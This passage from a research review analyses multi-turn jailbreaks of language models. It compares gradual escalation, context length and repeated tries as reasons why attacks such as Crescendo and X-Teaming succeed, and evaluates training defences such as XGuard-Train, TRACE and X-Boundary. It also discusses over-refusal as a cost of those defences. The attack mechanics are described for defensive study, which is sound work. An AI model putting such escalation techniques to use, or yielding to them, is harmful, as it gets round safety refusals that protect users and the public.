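This account also has trouble explaining gradual escalation, because harmless answers are only weak evidence that an assistant is compliant. The demonstrations in Zhang and colleagues' attacks contain openly harmful answers, which a safe assistant would rarely write, but the early replies in a Crescendo conversation are harmless, and a safe assistant would write them too. Suppose a compliant assistant answers a harmless question 95% of the time and a cautious one 90% of the time. Each answer then adds only $\log(0.95/0.90) \approx 0.05$ to the log-odds that the assistant is compliant. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, it would take about 128 such answers to make a compliant assistant as likely as a cautious one, while successful Crescendo attacks often need only a few turns.

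The later steps in an escalation may be borderline requests. If a model sometimes refuses to call the user a bozo, then its agreeing is evidence of how compliant it is in that conversation. Such evidence would help explain the last part of an escalation, but not the harmless opening.

Alternatively, the context may be evidence about the conversation's subject and style rather than the assistant's willingness to cause harm. In the library example, several replies about an author's methods are strong evidence that the conversation is literary analysis, where naming the murderer is normal. Bayes' rule still applies, but with different hypotheses, so harmless replies can now strongly affect the model's prediction of what comes next.

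This second version fits better with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that the representation of a harmful answer moves towards the benign examples as the conversation goes on. If the conversation had simply shifted the model into a harmful mode, one might expect the answer to keep looking harmful. But it is hard to rule out either version, given the disagreement described in the previous section over whether models register the harm.

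### Whose words matter?

In their flattening test, Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into one user message, and this made little difference. The content seems to have mattered more than who wrote it. This is evidence against the idea that a model tends to stay consistent with itself, because if it did, it should matter that the earlier replies are its own.

Five conversations with one family of models can't settle the question, but other results suggest that splitting text into turns can matter, though it doesn't always make models more compliant. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, compressing the conversation into one user message generally made harmful and harmless conversations harder to tell apart inside the model, so turn boundaries affected how it processed the text. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that the same content succeeded more often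 as alternating turns than as one message, although the single message still did far better than a direct request. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) found that presenting the history as turns made models more cautious when answering harmless factual questions.

The best evidence that models treat their own earlier answers differently from other text comes from a related task, judging past actions. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears in their own earlier turn than when a user presents it. Merely telling a model that it wrote the action has little effect. Deciding whether to grant the next request is a different task, but the same leniency could plausibly make a further step look more acceptable.

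Researchers have also tested the influence of a model's earlier replies by removing them. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos over several turns, and hiding their earlier replies from them raised the accuracy of the final answer by 6 to 12 percentage points. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that removing a model's replies from ordinary conversations often barely changed the quality of its next answer. In multi-turn maths problems, however, removing them recovered some of the performance that models had lost, which suggests that premature answers had made later ones worse. Both studies measured accuracy or quality rather than susceptibility to jailbreaks. In the one comparable test on jailbreaks, Bullwinkel and colleagues masked the model's replies, which had a marked effect for only some of the goals.

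Earlier answers can also help an attack without changing the target model's behaviour, because the attacker reads them. *D-Judge* (2026) tested a defence that rewrites the target's replies so that they keep their meaning but mislead the attacker's internal judge. Rewriting only the first reply substantially reduced the success of X-Teaming, which then based its later messages on a false assessment of its progress. An adaptive attack may therefore depend on the target's replies partly because the attacker uses them to decide what to ask next.

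A cleaner experiment would keep the user's messages fixed and change only what the model had said. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) introduces such a method for ordinary tasks. The method edits one of the model's turns at a time, then replays the recorded user messages to find which turns influenced the result. Using it on escalating conversations could separate how the model's replies affect its own later answers from how they help the attacker.

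### Stated beliefs also shift

Context can change a model's answers even when the requests don't escalate. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a set of questions, had them discuss or read something, and then asked the same questions again. They use "stated belief" to mean the position a model takes in its answer, and make no claim about what it believes internally.

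In one experiment, pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and whether an assistant should answer particular risky requests. For the risky requests, the researchers chose cases in which one model had agreed to answer and the other had refused. In another experiment, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered questions on political issues. The shares of stated beliefs that changed, in percent, were:

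| Model | After ten rounds of debate | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 18.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 6.7 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 |

The two columns cover different questions, so they don't show that debate is more powerful than reading. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because a model that is undecided about a dilemma can give a different answer the second time.

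Commitment alone does not easily explain the reading results, because the models had not first agreed to a small request and the text that changed their answers came from other people. The same problem arises in the debates, where each model argued for one side for ten rounds. A strong tendency towards self-consistency should have kept it on that side, but GPT-5 changed its answer more than half the time. This suggests that the other side's arguments can outweigh a model's own earlier statements.

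Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models' actions changed, such as which tools they chose for a task. After debate, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs shifted mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. A model's stated position on a risky request may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do later in the conversation.

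### What the human analogy explains

The analogy with people would explain the models' behavior if models learned from people to behave consistently. Meincke and colleagues consider this the most plausible account of their results, although they say they don't know the cause. Human writing contains many examples of people following through on earlier commitments, and a model trained to predict such writing would learn the pattern. Training on human feedback might then strengthen it by rewarding polite and cooperative replies. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan about a small piece of supporting evidence from another tactic. Telling a model that people in a survey had endorsed a request made it more likely to comply, but telling it that AIs had endorsed the request made no difference.

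The log-odds account also resembles self-perception in people. A person who has done a favour may conclude that they are helpful, and act accordingly. In the log-odds account, earlier replies are evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking, and the next reply follows from that evidence. This account doesn't require the model to have a self-image or a wish to seem consistent.

In other ways, models differ from people. The human foot-in-the-door effect doesn't depend on the delay between requests, but a model with no stored history loses all trace of earlier compliance when a new conversation begins. In people, the technique needs a prosocial request, but the models in the Wharton study became more willing to insult users and explain how to make regulated drugs. For these cases, "foot in the door" describes the order of the requests but doesn't explain why that order works. Testing whether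 the order is essential requires comparing escalation with plain repetition, as Li and colleagues did.

If a model complies because it complied with earlier requests, developers could weaken a gradual-escalation attack by hiding some of the model's earlier replies or by keeping its refusals in the context. If it complies because the whole conversation makes the harmful answer look ordinary, hiding its replies would help less, because the user's messages would still provide much of what makes the answer look ordinary.

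## Escalation, length or repeated tries as the cause of success

A gradual-escalation attack differs from a direct request in several ways. The requests come in a particular order, the model has read far more text by the time it gives the harmful answer, and the attacker has had many chances to get that answer. Researchers have used each of these differences to explain why the attacks succeed.

Li and colleagues, whose survey supplied the taxonomy in section two, describe two hypotheses about why these attacks succeed. The organization hypothesis attributes success to how the attacker orders the steps toward the harmful goal. It predicts that an escalating conversation will succeed more often than a disordered one of the same length. The accumulation hypothesis attributes success to the volume of context, so a long history weakens refusals however the attacker arranges it. *Jailbreaking in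 the Haystack* (2025) argues for a strong version of the accumulation hypothesis, in which context length is "a primary driver of safety degradation" even if the whole context is harmless.

According to Corll's *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), Yang and colleagues found in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) that multi-turn jailbreaks are roughly equivalent to resampling, which means repeating a single-turn attack until the model happens to comply.

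The choice of defence depends on why these attacks succeed. A provider can count or limit repeated tries fairly easily, but if the order of requests matters, it needs a model or monitor that follows how a conversation develops.

### Escalation against persistence

Li and colleagues tested the organization hypothesis on four models with 100 harmful goals. In the direct condition, the attacker simply asked for the goal. In the persistence condition, the attacker rephrased the request slightly after each refusal and tried again, up to ten times. In the escalation condition, the Foot-in-the-Door attack started with safe, related topics and made its requests gradually more sensitive, also within ten turns. GPT-4o judged the replies, and an attack succeeded if any reply scored at least 4 out of 5 for harm. The success rates, in percent, were:

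| Model | Direct request | Persistence | Escalation | Ceiling for ten separate direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34 | 37 | 96 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 | over 99 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 | 72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 9 | 44 | 40 |

Persistence added 2 to 6 percentage points to the success rate of direct requests, while escalation added 39 to 62. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that organising the content helps more than sending more requests.

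The result shows that repeatedly pressing a model within one conversation works badly. It is weaker evidence about resampling, which starts a new conversation each time. In the persistence condition, the model's context presumably included its own earlier refusals at each new attempt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, observed that explicit refusals in the history can reinforce defensive behaviour in later turns. The log-odds account in the previous section predicts the same effect. Persistence may therefore have done badly because each failed try made the next one less likely to succeed.

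The last column of the table estimates what separate tries could have achieved. It comes from a calculation, not from the experiment. If every goal had the same chance $p$ of success in a new conversation, ten independent direct requests would reach a share $1-(1-p)^{10}$ of the goals. For GPT-4o, that is $1-0.88^{10}$, or about 72%, which is almost exactly what escalation achieved. On the other models, escalation did about as well as this ceiling or somewhat worse. (The 40% for Llama-3.3-70B rests on only five successful requests, so it is very rough.)

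Ten real attempts would probably fall short of the ceiling because some goals are harder than others, as Crescendo's results on Claude Opus 4.6 showed in section three. Escalation may well beat resampling, perhaps by a lot, but the experiment can't show this without a condition in which the attacker repeats the direct request in new conversations.

It is also a weak test of length. Li and colleagues describe the persistence and escalation conversations as comparable in length. They had similar numbers of turns, but the escalating conversations probably contained more text, because refusals tend to be much shorter than full answers.

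Finally, the judge had more chances to err in favour of escalation. It could wrongly accept any of several sensitive replies, but it would rarely mistake a refusal for a success. The Foot-in-the-Door attack is especially vulnerable to this problem, since most of its successes disappeared when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. Li and colleagues at least used the same judge in every condition, and it would have to be very lenient to explain the whole gap.

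### Rising, repeated and random requests

A second experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to isolating order. Before each of 50 harmful requests, the attacker asked a series of auxiliary questions that already carried labels for how malicious they were. The questions became steadily more malicious, or stayed mild throughout, or came in a random order. The number of turns was the same in all three conditions. The final success rates, in percent, were:

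| Model | Rising | Mild questions repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96 | 96 | 24 |
| Vicuna-13b | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| Mistral | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| ChatGLM | 74 | 66 | 60 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama-3 | 82 | 46 | 48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72 | 48 | 66 |

In Li and colleagues' results, escalation had a large advantage over repeating mild questions only on Llama-3 and Gemma-2, where it succeeded on 18 and 12 more of the 50 goals. Mild repetition did exactly as well on both Vicuna models and came within ten points, or five goals, on Mistral, ChatGLM and Qwen2. These results support a narrower claim than the paper makes. It says the rising order achieved the highest rates across all the models, with the largest gaps on well-defended ones such as ChatGLM and Llama-3, but the gap on ChatGLM was eight points, or four goals.

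Asking the questions in random order worked very badly on the Vicuna models but made little or no difference on Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma-2. On Gemma-2 it even beat mild repetition by 18 points, which suggests that including some more malicious questions may matter more than where they are placed. A random order can also put a very malicious question near the start and provoke an early refusal, so its failures may partly come from that refusal staying in the conversation history. The rising order clearly beat both alternatives on only one of the seven models, Llama-3.

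The results for the Vicuna models are a little odd because the two conditions have the same success rates and the same average harm scores to two decimal places. Perhaps most of these attacks succeeded before the mild and rising sequences diverged. If so, the Vicuna results can't show whether escalation adds to the effect of mild questions, because those attacks succeeded without escalation.

Mild repetition was surprisingly effective even where escalation did better. It raised success rates from 0% to 46% on Llama-3 and from 2% to 48% on Gemma-2, with the starting rates inferred from the gains that Li and colleagues report. These results don't clearly support the accumulation hypothesis, because the repeated questions were mildly malicious and may have worked through their content. A neutral conversation with the same number of turns, such as one about the weather, would have been a better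 test of length. All seven models are also small open ones from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

### Length without escalation

Other researchers have tested length more directly by adding text that doesn't build toward the harmful request. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. They padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens of random text and, in some tests, with fiction or encyclopedia articles.

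The effect of random padding depended on the model. As the context grew, GPT-4.1-nano went from refusing about 5% of harmful tasks to refusing about 40%. Grok 4 Fast refused less, starting at about 80%. Its rate at the longest context was about 10% according to the abstract, but the only change given in the main text is that the rate halved. GPT-5's refusal rate started very high and did not fall. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at moderate lengths and more again near the limit of its context window.

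A model that refused less was not always more dangerous. At 200,000 tokens, Grok's performance on harmless tasks fell to zero, so it was failing at almost everything. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* found a milder version of the same problem, in which longer contexts made some models refuse less without making the attack succeed more often. The text added to lengthen the context was harmless but not random, so its content may have contributed to the effects the paper attributes to length.

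These contexts are far longer than a typical gradual-escalation attack. Ten turns of ordinary conversation usually contain several thousand tokens, while GPT-4.1-nano's refusals changed little until the padding passed 10,000 tokens. Length may therefore contribute little to an attack that succeeds in five turns, even if it weakens refusals in a context as long as a book.

The best evidence at conversational lengths comes from ordinary tasks, such as database queries and maths problems. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged", then had the model answer the last message again. Across 264 conversations, average performance on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.069. When the word was repeated to match the length of each original reply, performance rose by 0.068, so shortening the replies added almost nothing to the gain from removing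 their content. These tasks measure accuracy, not refusal, but the comparison shows how to separate the effect of content from that of length.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* ran a similar control on the model's internal representations. It placed harmful and harmless goals after neutral filler turns, at the same depth as in a real attack, and derived a direction that separates the two kinds of goal. This direction was less reliable than one derived from real attacks. The model therefore represents a request late in a harmless conversation differently from one at the end of an attack, but the study did not test whether the model was more likely to comply.

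Length may matter more when a harmful request is also broken into pieces. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested 15 leading models on harmful requests, some stated openly and some split into fragments that the model had to find and combine. The models generally refused the open requests, but refused less when they had to infer the goal from fragments, particularly in longer contexts. Tests with harmless material confirmed that the models could often combine the fragments, so the main problem was that they failed to refuse requests they had understood. This fits neither hypothesis neatly, because the effect of length depended on how the harmful content was arranged.

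### What repeated tries can explain

According to Corll, Yang and colleagues found that success follows a saturating curve,

$$S(k) = A - B e^{-ck},$$

where $S(k)$ is the success rate after $k$ attempts, $A$ is the level at which it flattens out, $B$ sets how far below that level the curve starts, and $c$ is how fast it gets there.

Resampling produces a curve of this kind. Suppose an attack can reach a share $A$ of the goals, and each independent attempt at one of these goals succeeds with probability $p$. After $k$ attempts the expected success rate is

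$$S(k) = A\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = A - A e^{-ck}, \qquad c = -\ln(1-p).$$

With invented values of $A = 0.8$ and $p = 0.3$, the success rate is 24% after one attempt, 41% after two, 67% after five and 78% after ten. The rate rises because each attempt adds another chance, not because the attacker improves. It levels off because the remaining goals are increasingly those the attack can't reach.

Repeated tries can account for some impressive multi-turn results. *AutoAdv* (2025) describes an automated attack that succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% of the time within five, and suggests that extended interaction weakens the model's defences. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. The real attempts were probably neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, so the close match may be a coincidence. Still, the rise from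 35% to 86% is not, by itself, evidence that extended interaction weakens the model's defences.

A good fit to the curve isn't proof of resampling either, because many processes level off. Another test could measure how likely attacks that have not yet succeeded are to succeed on the next turn. Under resampling, this chance should stay level or fall, since the easiest goals drop out first. Under the log-odds account, it should rise at first as earlier compliance accumulates. But it would also rise simply because an escalating attacker doesn't ask for anything harmful in the first few turns.

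Cutting the number of tries is a more promising test. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the attackers' budgets, the success rates of Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming fell by 12 to 36 percentage points on each of four models. Crescendo's rate changed by −3.2 to +5.0 points, and Foot-in-the-Door's by −7.5 to 0. So the attacks that rely most on gradual escalation depended least on extra tries. However, even the smaller budget allowed several tries, and Crescendo had fewer to lose because its original settings stop well short of the larger budget's limit.

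Song and colleagues allowed only one attempt. For the same harmful goals, their scripted conversations succeeded more often than single adversarial prompts from an automated generator. This is weak evidence against the view that repeated tries alone explain success, because they had kept scripts that already worked on other models, and a script of several turns still gives the target model several chances to produce a harmful answer.

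Gradual escalation isn't literal repetition. Corll built a detector that blocks a conversation if at least four user messages in a row have very similar wording. It caught none of the Crescendo-style attacks in one public collection, so any attacker who is retrying in these conversations changes the wording a great deal between tries. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' claim, which is about success rates and doesn't require the messages to look alike.

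Extra turns sometimes bring almost no benefit. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get an AI agent to make payments it should not authorise. For attacks that used forged receipts, successes rose from 1 in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn ones. The other six families of attack together succeeded in 9 of 36,020 single-turn attempts and 18 of 34,253 multi-turn ones. If length or retries weakened models in general, we would expect a broader effect. The attacks sought unauthorised payments rather than harmful answers, and *APort Vault* warns against generalising, but the results show how one technique can produce most of an average multi-turn advantage.

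### How much of the history an attack needs

Wei and colleagues took conversations in which an attack had succeeded and tested how much of the history the attack needed. They removed the earliest user messages and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies. If the shortened attack reached the same judge score as the original, within a small tolerance, the removed messages had not been necessary.

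They call the smallest number of recent messages that passes this test the effective horizon. If $s_T$ is the score at the last turn of the original attack and $\tilde{s}_k$ is the score when only the last $k$ messages remain, then

$$H = \min\{\,k : \tilde{s}_k \ge s_T - \varepsilon\,\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Suppose a five-message conversation got the library's model to name the murderer. If the last message alone fails, and so do the last two, but the last three get the name again, the effective horizon is three, or 0.6 of the conversation.

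Wei and colleagues measured this ratio for two attacks with at most five turns each. X-Teaming targeted Llama-3.3-70B, and TROJail, which trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, targeted the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In two-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, which means that the last message was enough by itself in 54% and 64% of cases. In longer attacks, the average was between about 0.5 and 0.6. A larger run of X-Teaming produced 111 successful five-turn attacks with an average ratio of 0.51, so about half of the user's messages were enough, on average, to repeat the success.

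Wei and colleagues stress that the removed turns may still have been needed to discover the later ones. An adaptive attacker uses the model's answers to decide what to ask next, and the resulting question may then work without the exchange that led to it.

The figure of one half is also hard to interpret because every replay is a new try. Suppose the earlier messages made no difference and each replay had a 20% chance of success, whatever its length. Someone who tested the last message, then the last two and so on, and recorded the shortest version that worked, would still find an average ratio of 0.51 among five-turn attacks that at least one replay reproduced. With a 50% chance per replay, the average would be 0.37. A ratio near one half therefore doesn't show that an attack needed half of its history, since it may have needed none and the shorter replays may have failed by chance. Replaying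 each version several times, as Wei and colleagues suggest, would help to settle this.

The measurement does show that these attacks often don't need the full conversation, since otherwise the ratio would be close to 1. If the last message works alone, it is an ordinary jailbreak, however the attacker found it. It is less clear whether Crescendo can also work without the full conversation. Its later messages rely on earlier replies, and in the LLaMA-2 experiment in section two, the model became unlikely to comply once the first message was removed.

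### Which findings conflict

Li and colleagues find that escalation easily beats repetition, while Yang and colleagues find that multi-turn attacks amount to little more than repetition. Both results could be right if earlier refusals in a conversation make further tries less effective. The persistent attacker in Li and colleagues' test stayed in the same conversation, whereas a resampling attacker would start a new one for each try.

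The effective horizon also does not contradict the organization hypothesis. Wei and colleagues removed the earliest messages and left the others in order, so a short escalation could remain. They also studied different attacks.

Length affects some models in some settings, and the direction varies. GPT-4.1-nano refused far more often as the harmless context grew, and GPT-5 showed no decline in refusals. These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that long, harmless contexts weaken refusals. Li and colleagues claim a general advantage for a rising order, but in their own study repeated mild questions did nearly as well on five models.

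### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would keep the final message exactly the same and change only what comes before it. The message would have to make sense on its own, for example a request for the name of the murderer in a particular novel. Researchers would run each version many times in new conversations and judge only the last reply, so that every run counted as one try. The explanations then predict different success rates:

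| Before the final message | If order matters | If length matters | If only tries matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low | Low | The same in every row |
| Harmless filler of equal length | Low | High | The same in every row |
| The earlier turns, shuffled | Low | High | The same in every row |
| The earlier turns, in order | High | High | The same in every row |

Another possibility is that the shuffled turns work as well as the ordered ones while the filler has no effect. This would mean that related content matters more than its order or length, which we would expect if the conversation works by making the answer look like literary analysis. This may be why repeated mild questions did so well in Li and colleagues' test.

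The experiment would also need to compare escalation with repeated independent tries. If an escalating conversation has ten turns, the attacker should also get to make the direct request in ten new conversations, and one success should be enough for either method. Messages that the attacker retracts would have to count as tries, or escalation would get extra tries that the comparison leaves out.

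Shuffling is the hardest part to do well. If the model writes new replies to the shuffled messages, the content of the replies changes along with their order. If the researchers keep the old replies, some will refer to things that nobody has mentioned yet, and the model may react to the confusion. Using independent questions would avoid this but would also remove much of what makes an attack like Crescendo work.

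Parts of this design already exist. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* compared the full history with no history and with harmless filler, but it measured the model's internal representations, not its compliance. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* matched the length of replaced replies. For one model, it also replayed unedited conversations to see how much the outcome changed just because the model answered again. A study that combines these controls should report results separately for each model and attack, because an average would hide the differences between them. Escalation gained 36 points over mild repetition on Llama-3 but nothing on either Vicuna model.

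## Training models on whole conversations

If much of the published safety data consists of single requests, one remedy is to also train models on conversations that contain attacks. Developers usually collect these by running automated attacks against a model. Where an attack succeeded, they replace the harmful reply with a safe one that fits the dialogue. They then add harmless conversations, ideally ones that resemble the attacks, and train the model on each reply together with everything that came before it.

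In the library example, the collected conversation ends with the model naming the murderer. The new last reply might continue discussing the author's tricks but decline to say which character benefits from this trick. The rest of the conversation stays the same, so the model learns to stop partway through a conversation it has cooperated with so far. A matching harmless conversation could cover the same tricks and end with a question about the author's style, which the model should answer in full.

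The simplest version of this training raises the probability of the replies that the developers want. If $h_t$ is the conversation up to and including the user's message at turn $t$, and $\tilde{a}_t$ is the desired reply, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in C} \log \pi(\tilde{a}_t \mid h_t),$$

where $C$ is the set of turns that the model learns from. Preference training uses the formula from the first section, with $h_t$ in place of the single request $x$. Either way, developers have to decide which turns belong in $C$ and what the harmless conversations should look like.

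### XGuard-Train

In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced the attack of that name and XGuard-Train, then the largest open collection of multi-turn safety data. They used the attack to generate 30,000 conversations of about five turns each from 10,000 harmful goals in 13 categories. Where the attack succeeded, they replaced the harmful replies with refusals. The main earlier collection, SafeMTData, has 1,680 conversations based on ActorAttack.

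They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 14,000 of the conversations mixed with general instruction data, and compared it with a model trained on the general data alone. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 44.0% to 18.9%. For X-Teaming, the paper gives two results. The text reports a fall from 80.5% to 22.6%, but the table gives 52.2% for the model trained on the conversations and marks it as the result of a stronger attack, with 50 plans per goal and up to ten turns. The 80.5% has no such mark, so 22.6% is probably the fairer comparison, while 52.2% shows how often a more persistent attacker can succeed. The average over the two attacks fell from 62.3% to 20.8% or 35.6%, depending on which X-Teaming result is used.

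The training hardly changed Llama's general ability. Accuracy stayed at 65% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and at 59% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the same training reduced GSM8K accuracy from 70% to 63%, so the claim that it preserves general ability is better supported for Llama than for Qwen. Training Qwen on SafeMTData instead reduced its GSM8K accuracy much further, to 33%.

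A later test by another group, Miah and colleagues, was less favourable. They ran seven attacks against a model trained on XGuard-Train and measured an average success rate of 44.4%, compared with 74.9% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. X-Teaming itself still reached 58.3% of the goals. The XGuard-Train model also answered fewer harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, 87.5% compared with 93.0% for the ordinary model.

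### Which turns to correct

A model trained only on corrected final replies may still help with every step before the last. Correcting earlier replies could make it stop helping sooner, but most of those replies are harmless and honest users want them.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, tried correcting only the earlier turns that support the final harm. To find them, they removed one turn at a time from a successful attack and checked whether the final reply became less harmful. They then built preference pairs for both the supporting turns and the final one, with a different kind of rewrite for each. For comparison, they trained a second model without the supporting turns. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, were:

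| Measure | Original model | Final turn corrected | Supporting turns corrected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack, success rate | 47.17 | 17.61 | 15.72 |
| MUSE-A, success rate | 51.57 | 1.26 | 1.89 |
| Their own attack, success rate | 87.84 | 10.06 | 9.43 |
| Average success rate | 62.19 | 9.64 | 9.01 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 86.5 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| GPQA, accuracy | 34.2 | 32.0 | 35.6 |

(MUSE-A is another automated attack, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. The paper prints 58.63% as the original model's average, but its three rates average 62.19%.)

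Correcting the final turn accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The rates for the two trained models are consistent with a test on 159 goals per attack. If that was the test size, also correcting the supporting turns prevented three more successes out of 477 attempts, which could easily be chance. The gain on GPQA is larger, but that test has only a few hundred questions. He and colleagues argue that correcting supporting turns lets the model intervene earlier while avoiding needless refusals. A final success rate can't show when the model intervened, and the comparison doesn't test whether correcting harmless-looking turns leads to more needless refusals.

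Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, use reinforcement learning and reward the model only for how it handles the last turn. When they spread the reward over all the turns, the model became less safe, although it also refused fewer harmless requests. They attribute the loss of safety to the early turns, which are easy to answer and teach the model to comply. The method of He and colleagues is more selective, so the two results are compatible, but there is little evidence so far that correcting anything before the final turn helps much.

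### TRACE

The methods above teach a model what to reply but don't ask it to assess the conversation first. Trajectory Aware Reasoning, or TRACE, does. (He and colleagues also call their method TRACE, as do the developers of the method in section four that trains on single requests. The three are unrelated, and from here on the name means Trajectory Aware Reasoning.)

Before each reply, the model writes an assessment in four parts. It lists any signs of manipulation from a set of eleven cues, which include gradual escalation, claims of authority and splitting a task into pieces. It then describes a harmless and a harmful reading of what the user wants, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. With both readings in view, it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. The risk score determines the action:

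| Risk score | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Answer in full |
| 3 | Engage with caution |
| 4 or 5 | Decline |

Miah and colleagues included two readings because a model that considers only one may decide to refuse as soon as a subject sounds sensitive, then construct a justification. In the library example, a first question about how novelists mislead readers might score 9 for the harmless reading and 2 for the harmful one. When the user later asks who benefits from a particular trick in a particular novel, the scores might be 5 and 7, and the model should reveal less.

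For training data, Miah and colleagues collected 4,000 conversations from five attacks, including Crescendo and X-Teaming. They added 2,400 ordinary conversations and the 600 harmless but escalating ones from section two. They cut each attacked conversation at every user message, so a seven-turn conversation became seven examples, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the assessment for each. They replaced the original reply with a refusal only when Claude's assessment was to decline.

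The model first learns to imitate these examples. In the second stage, it writes eight different outputs for the same conversation, and each output earns a reward

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{score}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cue}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{con}}.$$

$R_{\text{score}}$ is 1 if the risk score matches Claude's, −0.2 if it is one point too high, −0.4 if it is one point too low, and −1 if it is further off. Underestimating a risk by one point therefore costs twice as much as overestimating it. If Claude listed $N$ cues, and the model found $F$ of them, missed $M$ and invented $I$ others, then

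$$R_{\text{cue}} = \max\left(-1,\ \frac{F - 0.5(M+I)}{N}\right).$$

$R_{\text{con}}$ measures consistency. One fifth of it depends on whether the declared action follows from the model's own risk score, and the rest depends on a judge model's rating of whether the reply suits the correct action. The judge gives −1 for refusing a question that deserves a full answer, the same score as for answering it with harmful content.

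Suppose the correct risk score is 4 and there are three cues. One output gives a score of 3, lists two of the cues and includes a false one, so $R_{\text{score}}$ is −0.4 and $R_{\text{cue}}$ is 0.33. If its reply reveals too much and is given −0.5 for consistency, the total is about −0.30. An output that gets everything right gets a reward of 1. Training makes outputs more likely if their reward is above the average of the eight outputs and less likely if it is below.

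On Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 74.9% to 14.5% on 120 goals that were not in the training data. The first stage alone reduced it to 29.0%. The best competing method, STAIR, which also trains models to reason about safety, reduced it to 31.4%. On Qwen3-8B, the full TRACE method reduced the average from 77.0% to 13.8%.

TRACE didn't make the model noticeably less helpful. It answered 93.3% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in full, compared with 93.0% for the original model and 53.1% for STAIR. GSM8K accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.6%. The assessment also takes time to write because it averages 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 in attacks.

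However, the harmless prompts in this test were single messages, so the 93.3% is weak evidence of how TRACE treats an honest user whose questions happen to escalate. That is the hardest case for a conversation-level defence. The 600 escalating conversations in the training data may well help, but a separate set of such conversations would be a better test.

### Keeping harmless requests out of the refusal region

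Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, propose that over-refusal, where a model refuses questions it should answer, comes from how the model represents text internally. They examined models after several kinds of safety training, including circuit breakers, which push the representations of harmful text away from their original positions. In these models, the representations of some harmless exchanges on sensitive subjects were mixed in with those of harmful ones. Training that suppresses the harmful representations then suppresses these harmless ones too, and the model refuses.

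X-Boundary adds a term to the circuit-breaker loss that keeps the two groups apart:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_r\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + c_e\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} + c_s\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(r_{\text{refusal}},\, r_{\text{borderline}})\bigr).$$

The first two terms are the circuit-breaker losses from section four, and the coefficients $c$ set the weight of each term. In the new term, $r_{\text{refusal}}$ represents a refusal of a harmful request, and $r_{\text{borderline}}$ represents a helpful answer to a harmless question on a sensitive subject. For the library's model, the borderline examples might be questions about how the author plants false clues.

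Lu and colleagues trained all the methods on data based on SafeMTData, then tested them against ActorAttack, Crescendo and a third attack called RedQueen. Averaged over these attacks and over four tests of over-refusal, their results for Llama-3-8B, in percent, were:

| Training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39.2 | 9.4 | 79.1 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 9.3 | 37.2 | 76.2 |
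| Preference training | 12.2 | 26.7 | 75.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 9.0 | 34.8 | 78.5 |
| X-Boundary | 9.2 | 14.8 | 78.7 |

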